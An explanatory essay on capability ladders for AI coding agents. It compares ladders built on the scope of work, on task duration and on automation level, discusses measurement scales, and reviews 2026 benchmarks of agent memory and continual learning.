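# Capability ladders for AI coding and agentic work, and what they tell us about timelines

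## What a capability ladder is

A capability ladder is an ordered list of stages meant to describe how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Each stage, or rung, has a stated condition for reaching it. AI companies, researchers and bloggers have proposed ladders for AI as a whole and for particular kinds of work, such as programming and AI research. People use them to report progress, and also to estimate from the progress so far when systems will reach the top. Whether such estimates work depends largely on what the rungs measure.

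### One job, made wider

Suppose a company sells subscriptions through a website, and it wants to add a cancellation button because customers currently have to cancel by email. Somebody writes down where the button goes, what it does to the customer's billing and what message appears afterwards. Building the button is feature-level work, meaning one bounded change to existing software that someone else has specified. An engineer edits a few files in the codebase (all the source code behind the service) and runs some tests. Because the tests check the result quickly and automatically, this is a verifiable task. Verifiable tasks work well in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, because they take little effort to score.

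A language model can write the code for the button if a person pastes in the right file. An agent is an AI model that acts in a loop, using tools and reading the results, with no person approving each step. For the button, it would open the files, edit them, run the tests and try again after a failure. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the term, even among the leading companies. OpenAI emphasizes the independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process and tools.

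Now suppose the company also wants annual plans, discounts and refunds in four currencies. This is project-level work, which involves planning, design choices and many connected changes toward one goal. Someone has to decide how the system will record a customer who cancels halfway through a discounted year, and a bad decision can pass every test written at the time. The size of the codebase also starts to matter, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In *My mental model for AI coding capability*, Ives calls this a "hard limit": once an application outgrows a single request, the model cannot properly consider all of it and starts leaving shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. "Hard" is probably too strong. Ives grants that indexing tools help, and an agent can search the code and load only the parts it needs, although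 it still has to know what to look for.

Running the service for years is a still wider task. Payment providers change their rules, the people who chose the design leave, and some faults show up only once a month. Another company then asks an engineer who lived through all this to review the plan for a new billing system, and the engineer warns that the refund logic will cause trouble in its second year. Domain intuition is this kind of judgment, built up over several projects in a field. No test can confirm the engineer's advice on the day it is given.

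People acquire such judgment on the job. The AI counterpart is continual learning, which means gaining lasting skill and knowledge while working, not only in training. The software blogger ezyang (2026) imagines a model with this ability joining a team like a new hire and slowly building up context by reading code, talking to people and doing projects. Thinking faster would help less than one might expect, because the model could only get the experience of putting a feature into production by doing it, "however long that takes". Reaching the top of the ladder would therefore take time even for a model that thinks quickly. It may take less time than it takes people if many copies of a model can pool what they learn, but the argument leaves that open.

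### Quantity, cut points and tests

The billing story runs in a sensible order, but it isn't a ladder. A ladder needs a quantity that rises from bottom to top, cut points that divide it into rungs, and a test for each cut point, so that two people looking at the same system put it on the same rung. "Can handle a whole project" has a rough quantity, the scope of the work, but it has no test, and its cut point is vague because it's unclear when a large feature becomes a project.

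For comparison, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) has all the parts in explicit form. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, with several batteries of tests in each. The score of an agent $\pi$ in family $f$ is its lowest score on any battery $B$ in that family:

$$F_f(\pi) = \inf_{B \in \mathcal{B}_f} F(\pi, B)$$

Level $\ell$ has a threshold $\theta_{f,\ell}$ for every family. Broadly, the agent reaches the level when $F_f(\pi) \ge \theta_{f,\ell}$ in all of them and it meets some further conditions on robustness. Using the lowest score prevents a system from reaching a higher level just because it did well on one favourable battery. The scheme is exact, but it can't be applied until someone picks the batteries and the thresholds, and most of the disagreement would be about those choices.

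Few ladders include tests for the cut points between levels. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) criticizes narrative ladders because they "typically lack operational gates", meaning such tests, as well as any treatment of measurement error or protection against gaming.

Good tests are hard to find, though. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, says a milestone should be unambiguous, indicate real impact, measure the thing of interest rather than an easier stand-in, and be impossible to meet with a trick. GPT-4, for example, passed the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that practising law takes. Tests based on real work avoid this problem but can have another. One such test might measure the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI can resolve. Once AI can resolve a certain kind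 of request, people use it to do so, those requests leave the list, and the share stays near zero however good the systems become. Counting closed requests avoids this, but the count depends on how widely people use the tools as well as how good the tools are.

Ladders for coding and research draw on four quantities:

- the scope of the work, from a feature to a project to a long-lived system;
- human time, usually as a time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that a model completes with a given probability;
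- the share of work left to people, as in the coding-tool levels of Dan Shapiro or Epoch AI's automation levels AL0 to AL5;
- the effect of removing people, or of removing the AI, on what an organisation can still produce.

These tend to rise together and are easy to confuse, but one can be high while another is low. Second Thoughts gives the example of fixing every spelling error in the comments of a large codebase, which could take a person weeks but has almost no scope.

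### Capability, autonomy and adoption

It can also be unclear whether a rung describes capability (what a system can do), autonomy (what people allow it to do alone) or adoption (what people use it for). Suppose an agent can build, test and release the cancellation button without help nine times in ten. The company is cautious because it handles payments, so an engineer must approve each change the agent proposes. Half the engineers have never switched it on. On a ladder based on scope, the agent reliably does feature-level work, but it ranks much lower on a ladder based on how much work the company still leaves to its people. If the company dropped the approval rule next year, the second rating would jump even though the model hadn't changed.

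*Position*, the 2024 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues that introduced the "Levels of AGI", separates capability from deployment and autonomy. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. One of the paper's principles is to judge potential rather than deployment, so a system that can do the tasks counts even if law, ethics or social resistance keeps it out of use. The paper rates autonomy on a separate six-level scale: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people may reasonably choose a lower one.

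Whether adoption is high or low, it is therefore weak evidence about capability. Second Thoughts expects AI's capabilities to run ahead of worker displacement in many jobs because of regulation and ordinary friction, but it also expects occasional cases where employers deploy AI before it is ready.

It is not always clear whether a ladder rates the model alone or the model plus everything around it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" on its output, but said it might be only "Competent" in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. A later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), opts to rate the whole system, tools included, and accepts the awkward result that a model's rating then depends on the software around it. This problem is especially serious for coding agents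 because they rely so heavily on tools.

### Order and distance

An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show who came first and second but not the gap between them. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps stand for equal amounts, so differences can be compared. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies this distinction to AI with the example of a leaderboard, which shows that model A is better than model B but not by how much. Formally, an ordinal scale allows any relabelling that preserves order, while an interval scale allows only a change of unit and zero point, which replaces $x$ with $ax + b$, where $a > 0$.

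Forecasting by extrapolation requires an interval ladder. If systems reached rung 1 of a five-rung ladder in 2023, rung 2 in 2024 and rung 3 in 2025, a straight line puts rung 5 in 2027. If the same rungs are numbered 1, 2, 3, 6 and 20 instead, the straight line puts the top rung in 2042, even though the order of the rungs and the observations are unchanged. An ordinal ladder gives no reason to prefer either numbering.

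Statistical ability scores, which estimate a hidden ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers, only partly avoid this problem. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) recounts that some researchers defend them as interval scales, while others reply that any order-preserving transformation of the scores gives an equally valid model. Human working time is appealing as a unit largely because time, like size, has a clear scale. Even so, we have to find out empirically whether going from ten-hour tasks to twenty-hour tasks is as big a step for a model as going from one hour to two.

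One can also try to design a ladder with equal steps. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) rate a task by the share $p$ of the world's population that would succeed at it, with difficulty $L = -\log_B p$. If the base $B$ is 10, tasks that 10 to 100% of people can do lie between 0 and 1, and tasks that 1 to 10% can do lie between 1 and 2. Each step up reduces the number of people who succeed by the same proportion. The drawback is that nobody has tested the world's population, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to extrapolate from existing samples.

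Perrier raises the more basic worry that a single line of capability may not exist, because one system may beat another at some tasks and lose at others. In that case, even their order is in doubt. Public claims are seldom this cautious. In September 2026, the Chinese trade outlet TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported an OpenAI executive as saying that the company was 80% of the way to AGI. Such a figure assumes that we know how much work remains, although nobody has done that work yet.

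### Two early general ladders

"Levels of AGI," which Morris and colleagues first posted in 2023, classifies AI systems by both performance and generality. Performance is how a system compares with people on a task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. Except on the lowest rungs, the ladder compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

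| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
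| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold | none yet |

Percentile differences don't measure the distance between levels. Expert is 40 percentile points above Competent, while Exceptional is only nine above Expert. Measured by rarity, following Romero and colleagues, the step to Exceptional is longer, because it goes from one person in ten to one in a hundred, while the step to Expert goes from one in two to one in ten. If skill follows a bell curve, the step to Expert is longer again, at about 1.3 standard deviations compared with 1.0 for the step to Exceptional. Morris and colleagues themselves warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear.

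The ladder has a quantity to measure and cut points, but no test. To count as general, a system must meet the threshold on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to list the tasks or set the proportion, though they expect it to be very high but below 100%. They describe what a good benchmark would look like but don't propose one.

DeepMind has since moved toward profiles. Burnell and colleagues, a group that includes Morris, describe the levels as a first step and propose measuring systems on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, learning and metacognition. A profile reports, for each faculty, the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. That sample is now a representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education instead of people skilled at the task, so the 50th percentile can be a much lower bar. The rival *A Definition of AGI* (2025)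 also has ten domains but adds the scores into a single percentage, 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's ladder became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) reported that the company had shown it to employees. The five levels, from lowest to highest, are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. According to PYMNTS, reasoners solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, agents can spend several days acting on a user's behalf, and AI at the "organizations" level can do the work of an organization. OpenAI placed itself at level 1, close to level 2.

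It is hard to find one quantity that increases at every level of this list. Chatbots are defined by a style of interaction, reasoners by a standard of performance, agents by a mix of autonomy and duration, innovators by novelty, and organizations by scope. A system need not reach the levels in order. For example, a model might produce a new theorem in one sitting and still be unable to run errands for three days. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) notes that AGI, the company's stated goal, is not on the list, and says OpenAI might well jump a level or two. *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (Axios, 2024) suggests that the companies may be replacing one set of vague terms with another.

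Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) quotes an OpenAI post from that month calling the levels "a work in progress". In September 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, placed the new o1 model at the beginning of level 2 and said that level 3 would follow "relatively quickly", according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). By January 2025, according to Enlightened Spectator, he was calling AGI "a very sloppy term" and saying that some people would apply it to each of the five levels. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) interprets this as a claim about history rather than a report of a measurement.

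No single ladder is standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under only one of five families of definition, the performance-based one. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, from 2024 and 2025 sources, but better evidence about the systems would not make the families agree, because they measure different things. Coding ladders differ even in their number of levels. Salesforce's has nine, while Shapiro's, which Willison (2026) summarises, copies the levels of driving automation and has six, counting from zero. The meaning of "Level 3" also varies. For Morris and colleagues it is the 90th percentile of skilled adults, for OpenAI it is an agent that works for days, and for Shapiro it is the stage at which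 AI writes most of the code and the programmer reviews it full time.

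## Ladders defined by the scope of the work

A scope ladder ranks a system by the size of the job it can take charge of. The billing example has four rungs: one feature, a whole project, a system that someone maintains for years, and the domain intuition an engineer carries to the next employer. No published AI ladder seems to use exactly these four rungs, and the nearest match is about people. *A series of ever-bigger problems*, an essay in the working engineer's newsletter Register Spill, describes a career as "single tickets, then big features, then multi-feature multi-week projects", followed by responsibility for a whole area.

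That career ladder changes what it measures partway up. From ticket to project, the problems get bigger, but someone else still assigns them. Engineers who own an area have to find the problems themselves, and usually get other people to help fix them. The two kinds of growth tend to come together in a human career, but they need not in an AI system, which might finish an enormous job that someone has specified and still be poor at noticing which job needs doing. For a human, reaching a higher step is also evidence that they can do the lower ones, since few people get an area without years of tickets first. Register Spill doesn't attach titles like "senior" or "staff" to the steps because companies draw the lines differently, so even for human engineers the steps have an order but no agreed cut points.

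Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar switch, from scope to time and supervision. It first describes chatbots that produced short snippets and later coding agents that sometimes wrote entire files, then today's agents, which "delegate hours of work to other agents".

### What each rung demands

| | One feature | A whole project | A system maintained for years | Domain intuition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
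| What the worker is given | a specified change and a codebase | a goal, with some constraints unstated | a running service and responsibility for it | a new problem in a familiar field |
| What it must decide | how to write the change | the design, the order of work, what to leave out | what to fix, what to rebuild, what not to touch | which plans will fail, and what to ask first |
| What it must remember | the files involved | its own earlier decisions and the reasons for them | why the system is the way it is, including what nobody wrote down | how earlier projects turned out |
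| When it learns of a mistake | within minutes, from tests | after days or weeks, when the parts don't fit | after months, from an outage or a change that has become too hard | after years, or never |
| How it typically fails | the code passes its tests but breaks an unwritten rule | the parts work separately but not together | patches pile up until every change is slow and risky | the advice is sound in general and wrong for this case |

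The delay before a mistake shows up probably matters most. A worker who finds out about a mistake within minutes can guess, run the tests and guess again, but when finding out takes two years, the worker has to be right beforehand or have seen something similar go wrong.

The size of a change doesn't determine its rung. *The Expertise Cliff* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that in mature codebases, agents write code that compiles and passes type checks but violates a rule the team never encoded because nobody knew it was necessary. The damage appears in production months later. A ten-line change to an old payment system can therefore require third-rung memory, while a weekend project in an empty folder may need none.

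The project rung splits into projects that are easy to check and need little novel thinking, and all others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) reports success on very large jobs, and its most optimistic claims are about the first kind. Unlike deciding what a billing system should look like in five years, rewriting a program in another language fits that description well, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

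On the third rung, most of the work often comes after the code runs. *Two things I believe about coding agents* (2026) describes a home-made tool that its writer uses almost daily. It isn't in any app store, and the writer has no idea whether it works in Chrome or Firefox. Addressing such gaps would turn "personal software" into a product. The essay says that most of the agent-built projects people get excited about have stopped short of that, though it grants that many teams do ship agent-written code.

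*Why Software Automation Is Hard*, an essay by a programmer with nearly 15 years' experience, explains how maintenance goes wrong. Each agent works from an incomplete picture, so it makes a local fix, and these fixes pile up when a team uses many separate agents on one codebase. The essay also gives the opposing case, in which agents become good enough to rewrite almost any program overnight and accumulated mess stops mattering. Such rewrites would help a lot with untidy code, but less when people have forgotten why the code works as it does, because whoever orders the rewrite still has to know which odd behaviours customers depend on.

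### ProSoftArena's five levels

*ProSoftArena* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that use professional programs, and it has a scope ladder of its own:

- **L1, operation:** use one core function of a program, such as adjusting the brightness of an image in Photoshop.
- **L2, software:** complete a professional task in one program, such as drawing a standard badminton court in AutoCAD.
- **L3, pipeline:** carry work across several programs, such as adding up street populations in mapping software and analysing them in Excel.
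- **L4, creative:** complete an open-ended task, such as designing a logo for a children's dental clinic.
- **L5, project:** deliver a real project over weeks or months, with several departments involved and requirements that change.

Of the 436 tasks, 252 are at L1, 164 at L2, and ten each at L3 and L4. L5 has none, and the benchmark leaves it to future work. Human experts needed 15 seconds on average for an L1 task, 83 seconds for L2 and about eight and a half minutes for L3, so each step takes roughly six times as long as the one before. A 40-hour week is about 280 times the L3 average, so the step up to a real project, which the benchmark doesn't test, is far larger than the measured steps. L4 doesn't fit the sequence very well, because making a logo is less specified than a three-program workflow but no bigger a job.

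The best agent succeeded on 24.4% of L2 tasks and on no L3 tasks. There were only ten L3 tasks, however, and an agent with a 24.4% chance on each would fail all ten about one time in sixteen. The results date from January 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since.

### Writely and Scalyr

Because there has been so little testing at the top of the ladder, the best descriptions of what large projects demand come from people who have run them. Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, has led software projects at both ends of the range and compares two of them in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*.

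In 2005 Newman, Sam Schillace and Claudia Carpenter spent about four months, or about one person-year in total, on the first version of Writely, which later became Google Docs. Newman wrote a server to store documents, Carpenter built the toolbar and other controls, and Schillace built the web page that tied everything together. Newman had to find a way to reconcile changes when several people edited the same document, and the other two struggled with buggy, badly documented browser features. But they could easily keep the whole system in mind. They fixed problems as they came up and didn't worry about the long-term consequences of their decisions.

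Scalyr, which Newman founded in 2011, took about 100 person-years. Over ten years, a team that grew to dozens of engineers built a system for searching huge volumes of logs (records of what programs do), so that customers could find faults in complicated web applications. Much of the work had no counterpart at Writely. The service ran on thousands of servers, and fixing faults one at a time would have been unsustainable. Engineers instead looked for patterns across many incidents and for a single safe change that would prevent a whole category of them.

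Midway through, the largest customer abruptly left and new ones were hard to find. After months of discussion, the company decided that its real advantage was its ability to process a lot of data quickly and cheaply, which it had treated as a minor detail. It then spent several years building on that. Someone had to work out which parts of the system needed to change, break the changes into steps the team could manage, and find ways to test the plan's critical assumptions early.

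A job also had to run across thousands of servers and return a result in a fraction of a second, and a change that looked harmless could make it too slow. Recording everything would have produced more data than the engineers could handle, so they had to know which few points to monitor.

Newman says that his 2005 self "would never have pulled it off", and that the habits that worked for Writely would often have got in the way. He says large projects demand three abilities that AI systems lacked when he wrote in late 2025. Context management means picking the relevant details out of everything a large project generates. Through continual learning, a project's veterans become experts on its particular faults and come to automatically write code that fits its design. Metacognition means examining where the team gets stuck, which techniques work and which skills the team still needs.

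The account is persuasive, but it rests on one engineer's memory of two projects that differ in more than size. Scalyr lasted thirty times as long, had paying customers to keep, and was a different kind of software. Some of the difficulty came from running a business, and some from coordinating dozens of people, which a group of AI agents might find easier or harder. Newman uses the 100-person-year figure to derive a date for full automation in the 2030s. A language-model researcher commented on the essay that projects in that field average three or four months and that even the large ones can be divided easily. If that's right, AI research may require a lower rung than software engineering does.

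### What a forgetful agent loses

More broadly, Newman argues that no number of separate small tasks adds up to the work on the Scalyr rung. An engineer who finishes one piece of a large project has written code but has also learned something, such as how an old part of the codebase works or a handy way to test a certain kind of operation. Some of these lessons mean little alone, but combined with twenty others they can lead the engineer to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does the piece and then loses its memory, the project keeps the code but not what the agent learned.

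Requiring every agent to write a report before it stops would preserve the testing trick, but probably not the nudge. To tell which of its faint impressions mattered, an agent would already need to understand the whole project.

The harm done by forgetting must depend on the tests. If tests can show whether the parts work together, a later agent can rediscover what an earlier one knew, and the result is mostly repeated work. This may be why AI systems can manage very large verifiable tasks without having solved Newman's problem. Without such tests, there is no sign that the knowledge has been lost.

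Long projects also make poor training material. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Newman describes the usual method as letting a model attempt a task and adjusting the model after each success or failure, which yields roughly one bit of learning per attempt. That is workable when a task takes minutes, but a month-long project yields only about one bit a month. A developer can pay to run many attempts in parallel, but a system that learned more from each attempt would need far fewer.

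### From assistant to senior engineer

Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, instead places the gap in knowing what a job needs when nobody has said. Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a command-line calculator, and it also builds an automated test suite, a crash reporter and telemetry (code that reports how people use the program). These additions would be absurd for a throwaway script, but leaving out the tests would be negligent if the program were about to go out to users. A crash reporter can be essential when developers can't reproduce the faults. Telemetry might suit a company's internal tool but would be inappropriate in an open-source program that runs only on the user's machine. The request is worded the same way in each case, and a senior engineer works out which situation applies, while a helpful assistant's first obligation is to do what the user asked.

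Yang considers several remedies. Someone could write down everything about a project's surroundings, but would have to start again for the next project. Someone could write reusable instructions for finding things out, but general advice tends to be less useful, and much of the finding out means talking to people. The remaining option is continual learning, in which the model joins a team and learns as a new hire would. Yang expects a "phase transition" when a job needs more context than the software around the model can supply during the work. People would also have to accept a model that asks many questions. A senior hire is expected to spend the first weeks asking about partner teams and priorities, but most users would find the same questions odd from a coding agent.

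*Why Software Automation Is Hard* adds reasons to doubt that writing everything down would work. An experienced engineer would have to write millions of words and would still leave out what comes to mind only when a task calls for it, such as the fact that everyone leaves a certain module alone because three attempts to change it went badly wrong. An agent also can't ask whenever it is unsure, because it would never finish anything if it checked every assumption. The essay therefore treats wrong guesses as unavoidable in a useful agent, not as a bug that developers will fix.

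### Whether domain intuition is one ability

The cases people cite as domain intuition look rather different. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, an agent hit a problem with Docker, a tool that packages programs so they run anywhere, blamed the build's architecture settings, and changed them. The developer had met this common fault many times and recognized that the build had copied in libraries made for the wrong type of processor. Spotting a pattern in a month of Scalyr's incidents takes years of experience with one system. Yang's senior engineer is judging what a situation requires, and the engineer who warns about refunds is predicting a failure two years away. *Grounded take on agentic coding*, also by an experienced engineer, likewise separates domain knowledge from familiarity with a project's codebase, and suggests both may matter more than ever now that agents write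 code so fast.

Second Thoughts calls "judgement" and "insight" crude labels that will probably turn out to cover many things, and asks whether even people can transfer these abilities between fields. If the labels do cover many things, a system would not reach the top rung all at once. It could get there for common faults years before it did for predictions about design, and two observers who agreed on everything it had done could still place it on different rungs.

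### Breadth in place of experience

Language models have read about far more projects than any engineer could work on. For common faults, this reading should be a fair substitute for experience, because so many people have encountered those faults and written about them. A model may still choose the wrong explanation, as the Docker case shows.

Models have broad knowledge only where enough has been written down. IBM's *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?* describes an MIT study which found that models do best on tasks that resemble their training examples. They tend to do worse in legacy systems, scientific computing and internal tools, where documentation may be thin. The top rung centres on knowing which designs failed after three years and why. Presumably little has been written about that either, since companies have little reason to publish it.

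It is less clear whether models can make up the difference by learning quickly. Newman points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions. A reader objected that the teenager also has about fifteen years of experience of the world. This is a good objection, and it supports the case for breadth. If general experience lets a teenager learn to drive that quickly, broad training might let a model learn a new job quickly too. Newman also considers sending copies of a model to learn every job and then merging what they learn. He doubts this would work, because the copies' networks would diverge and would contain confidential details about clients.

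Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and his former student Khurram Javed reject the substitution in principle. Their "big world hypothesis", set out in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do this. The hypothesis may well be true, but we can't tell from it how much updating an agent needs to work on a particular system, such as one for billing.

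### Notes, long context and retrieval

Most current agents keep experience outside the model rather than updating the model itself. They keep it in written notes, in a long record in the context window, or in a store from which software retrieves whatever looks relevant. In 2026, several groups measured how well this works.

Notes work when a person has already done the continual learning and the agents only have to read the result. In *When AI agents become contributors* (2026), published by the open-source software foundation CNCF, a maintainer describes writing a guide to the main reasons for rejecting AI-written changes. The guide covered about 90% of the maintainer's criteria for rejection, and the same mistakes stopped recurring, although the maintainer says this was intuition, not measurement.

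Notes that a model writes for itself do less well. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built sequences of problems that share a hidden structure. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels, and halfway through, a migration renames the tables. For each system they compared the average reward with memory of earlier problems, $\bar r^{\,\mathrm{sf}}$, and without it, $\bar r^{\,\mathrm{sl}}$, as a share of the room for improvement:

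$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\,\mathrm{sf}} - \bar r^{\,\mathrm{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\,\mathrm{sl}}}$$

A system that learned nothing scores zero, and one that reached the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ scores 100%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. The same model scored 18.2% with a notepad instead, and GPT-5.4 fell from 20.1% with its full history to 7.8% with a notepad. The retrieval system Mem0 scored 20.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4's full-history score, so not every memory product does as badly as the notepad. Agents often kept early beliefs after feedback had shown they were wrong, and on the software task even the top-ranked system improved very little.

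A long context has its own limits. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) compares agents working through up to 40 real software issues from one codebase in a single session with fresh starts on the same issues. A human engineer would normally be better at the fortieth issue than at the first. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored within a point of their fresh starts, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost more than five points. All three opened 24 to 32% fewer files, so something did carry over from earlier issues, but it saved effort without raising success. With the context window enlarged from 200,000 tokens (word fragments) to a million, the models kept more of their history, and all three scored below their fresh starts, by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek.

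Reusing old work can also carry errors into new tasks. In a companion test with a simulated phone, one agent wrote a script that fetched no more than 130 contacts, and the script was reused in later tasks with that limit still hidden in it. Runs succeeded 77.2% of the time with fixed-limit scripts and 86.7% of the time with scripts that checked they had fetched everything. The comparison is observational, so the agents that wrote careless scripts may have been careless in other ways.

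*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off with retrieval. Its agent, running on the fairly small model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved earlier tasks from a codebase and then attempted a new task. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, memory raised its success rate from 35.3% to as much as 42.6%. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, memory that included unrelated work caused slightly more failures than it prevented. The researchers read 115 failures in which memory had visibly shaped the bad decision. Agents had treated the old solution as the answer without checking that it still applied, most often by putting it in the wrong component or at the wrong stage.

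The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) similarly concludes that the quality of stored experience matters more than the amount. But curation can discard useful information. When Chen and colleagues gave the agent its raw history instead of a memory system's summaries, it needed about a third fewer steps than with no memory, apparently because the summaries had left out failed attempts and the order of events. Newman expects a forgetful agent to lose a similar kind of knowledge.

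*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests separately whether a useful memory helps a model and whether memory systems can find one. Each of its 111 tasks comes with a lesson from the codebase's history that had already helped one model. Given that lesson, four of five other models improved, by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, though the margins of error all included zero. When four memory systems had to extract and find lessons themselves, 11 of 12 pairings of model and system did no better than having no memory. Retrieval is clearly a weak point, but even the right lesson added little. A capable model can often solve these feature-sized tasks without prior experience of the codebase, which leaves little room for experience to help, so the result is weaker evidence about the upper rungs than it might seem.

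*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gets closer to them. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks of five levels each, with later levels building on earlier ones. One task involves a chip team that uses an old processor design. The team has to find which published bug fixes affect the design, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, satisfy a security reviewer, and document the faults in chips already sold. An agent must pass each level to see the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and completed 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second try at each level.

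Those figures don't establish that the agents failed to learn. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would complete about 24% of tasks and pass about 46% of levels, because failing one level forfeits all the levels above it. The scores are therefore nearly what an agent would get if experience neither helped nor hurt. The exam also comes with a ladder for learning, from T1, where fixed rules determine what an agent retains, to T5, where the agent sets its own research agenda. This ladder places current agents at T1 with signs of T2, where the agent decides what to learn from.

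Part of the weakness may come from training, since developers usually train agents on one task at a time. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model on sequences of six assistant tasks that followed a long earlier history, and based the reward for each task partly on how the later ones turned out. On software issues, which this training had not included, the model scored 6.0 points lower in one continuous session than with no history, compared with 21.9 points lower after ordinary training on the same data. It also ran tests more than twice as often. Learning to check what it carried forward removed most of the harm from a long history.

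## Ladders defined by how long a task takes people

Time is easier to measure than scope. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed ranking AI systems by how long human experts can spend on a task and still do worse than the system. He calls a system a $t$-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$ for each one. The time limit applies only to the experts, and Ngo sets aside how much computing power the AI uses.

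| Time the experts get | Tasks on which the system has to beat them |
|---|---|
| 1 second | trivia, recognizing objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | questions about a short text, looking up facts, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | exams, short articles, diagnosing patients, online errands |
| 1 day | insightful essays, new apps, scientific experiments |
| 1 month | founding a startup, supervising large projects, writing an operating system |
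| 1 year | basically everything |

In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. The main reason to rank tasks by time is that longer tasks make it harder to stay coherent. A long task takes a language model further from what it saw in training. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can gather fewer examples. The table stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always split longer projects into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. For groups, Ngo defines a $(t, n)$-AGI, which beats any $n$ people working together for time $t$. On this scale, superintelligence would be something like a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

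One commenter had spent a month or two on the early design of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. If someone then suggested a weaker laser, the commenter could start listing the consequences within a second, but this depended on weeks of building up concepts for a device that nobody had described online. Ngo replied that a month of novel lidar research is a one-month task and needs a 1-month AGI, and that it is unfair to quiz an AI on the exact questions one expert has been studying. The commenter also pointed out that one-month tasks differ a lot. For example, summarizing a 10,000-page book takes a person about a month, but looked much easier for an AI than the lidar work. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but expected the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise think.

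Domain intuition causes the same problem. The engineer who warns about the refund logic may have taken ten years to learn enough to give that one-minute warning, but a ladder based on task time counts only the minute. Another commenter noted that becoming a surgeon takes longer than a year, so a system could reach Ngo's top rung and still be unable to learn a profession that doesn't exist yet.

Ngo's ladder uses time to set clear cutoffs between rungs, but like DeepMind's levels, it has no test, because nobody has listed "most cognitive tasks" or timed experts on them.

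### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, published a measurement of this kind in March 2025. It covers a much narrower range of work than Ngo's definition and only requires a model to complete a task, not to outperform people at it. The result is a time horizon, usually given for a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for the second version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), released in January 2026.

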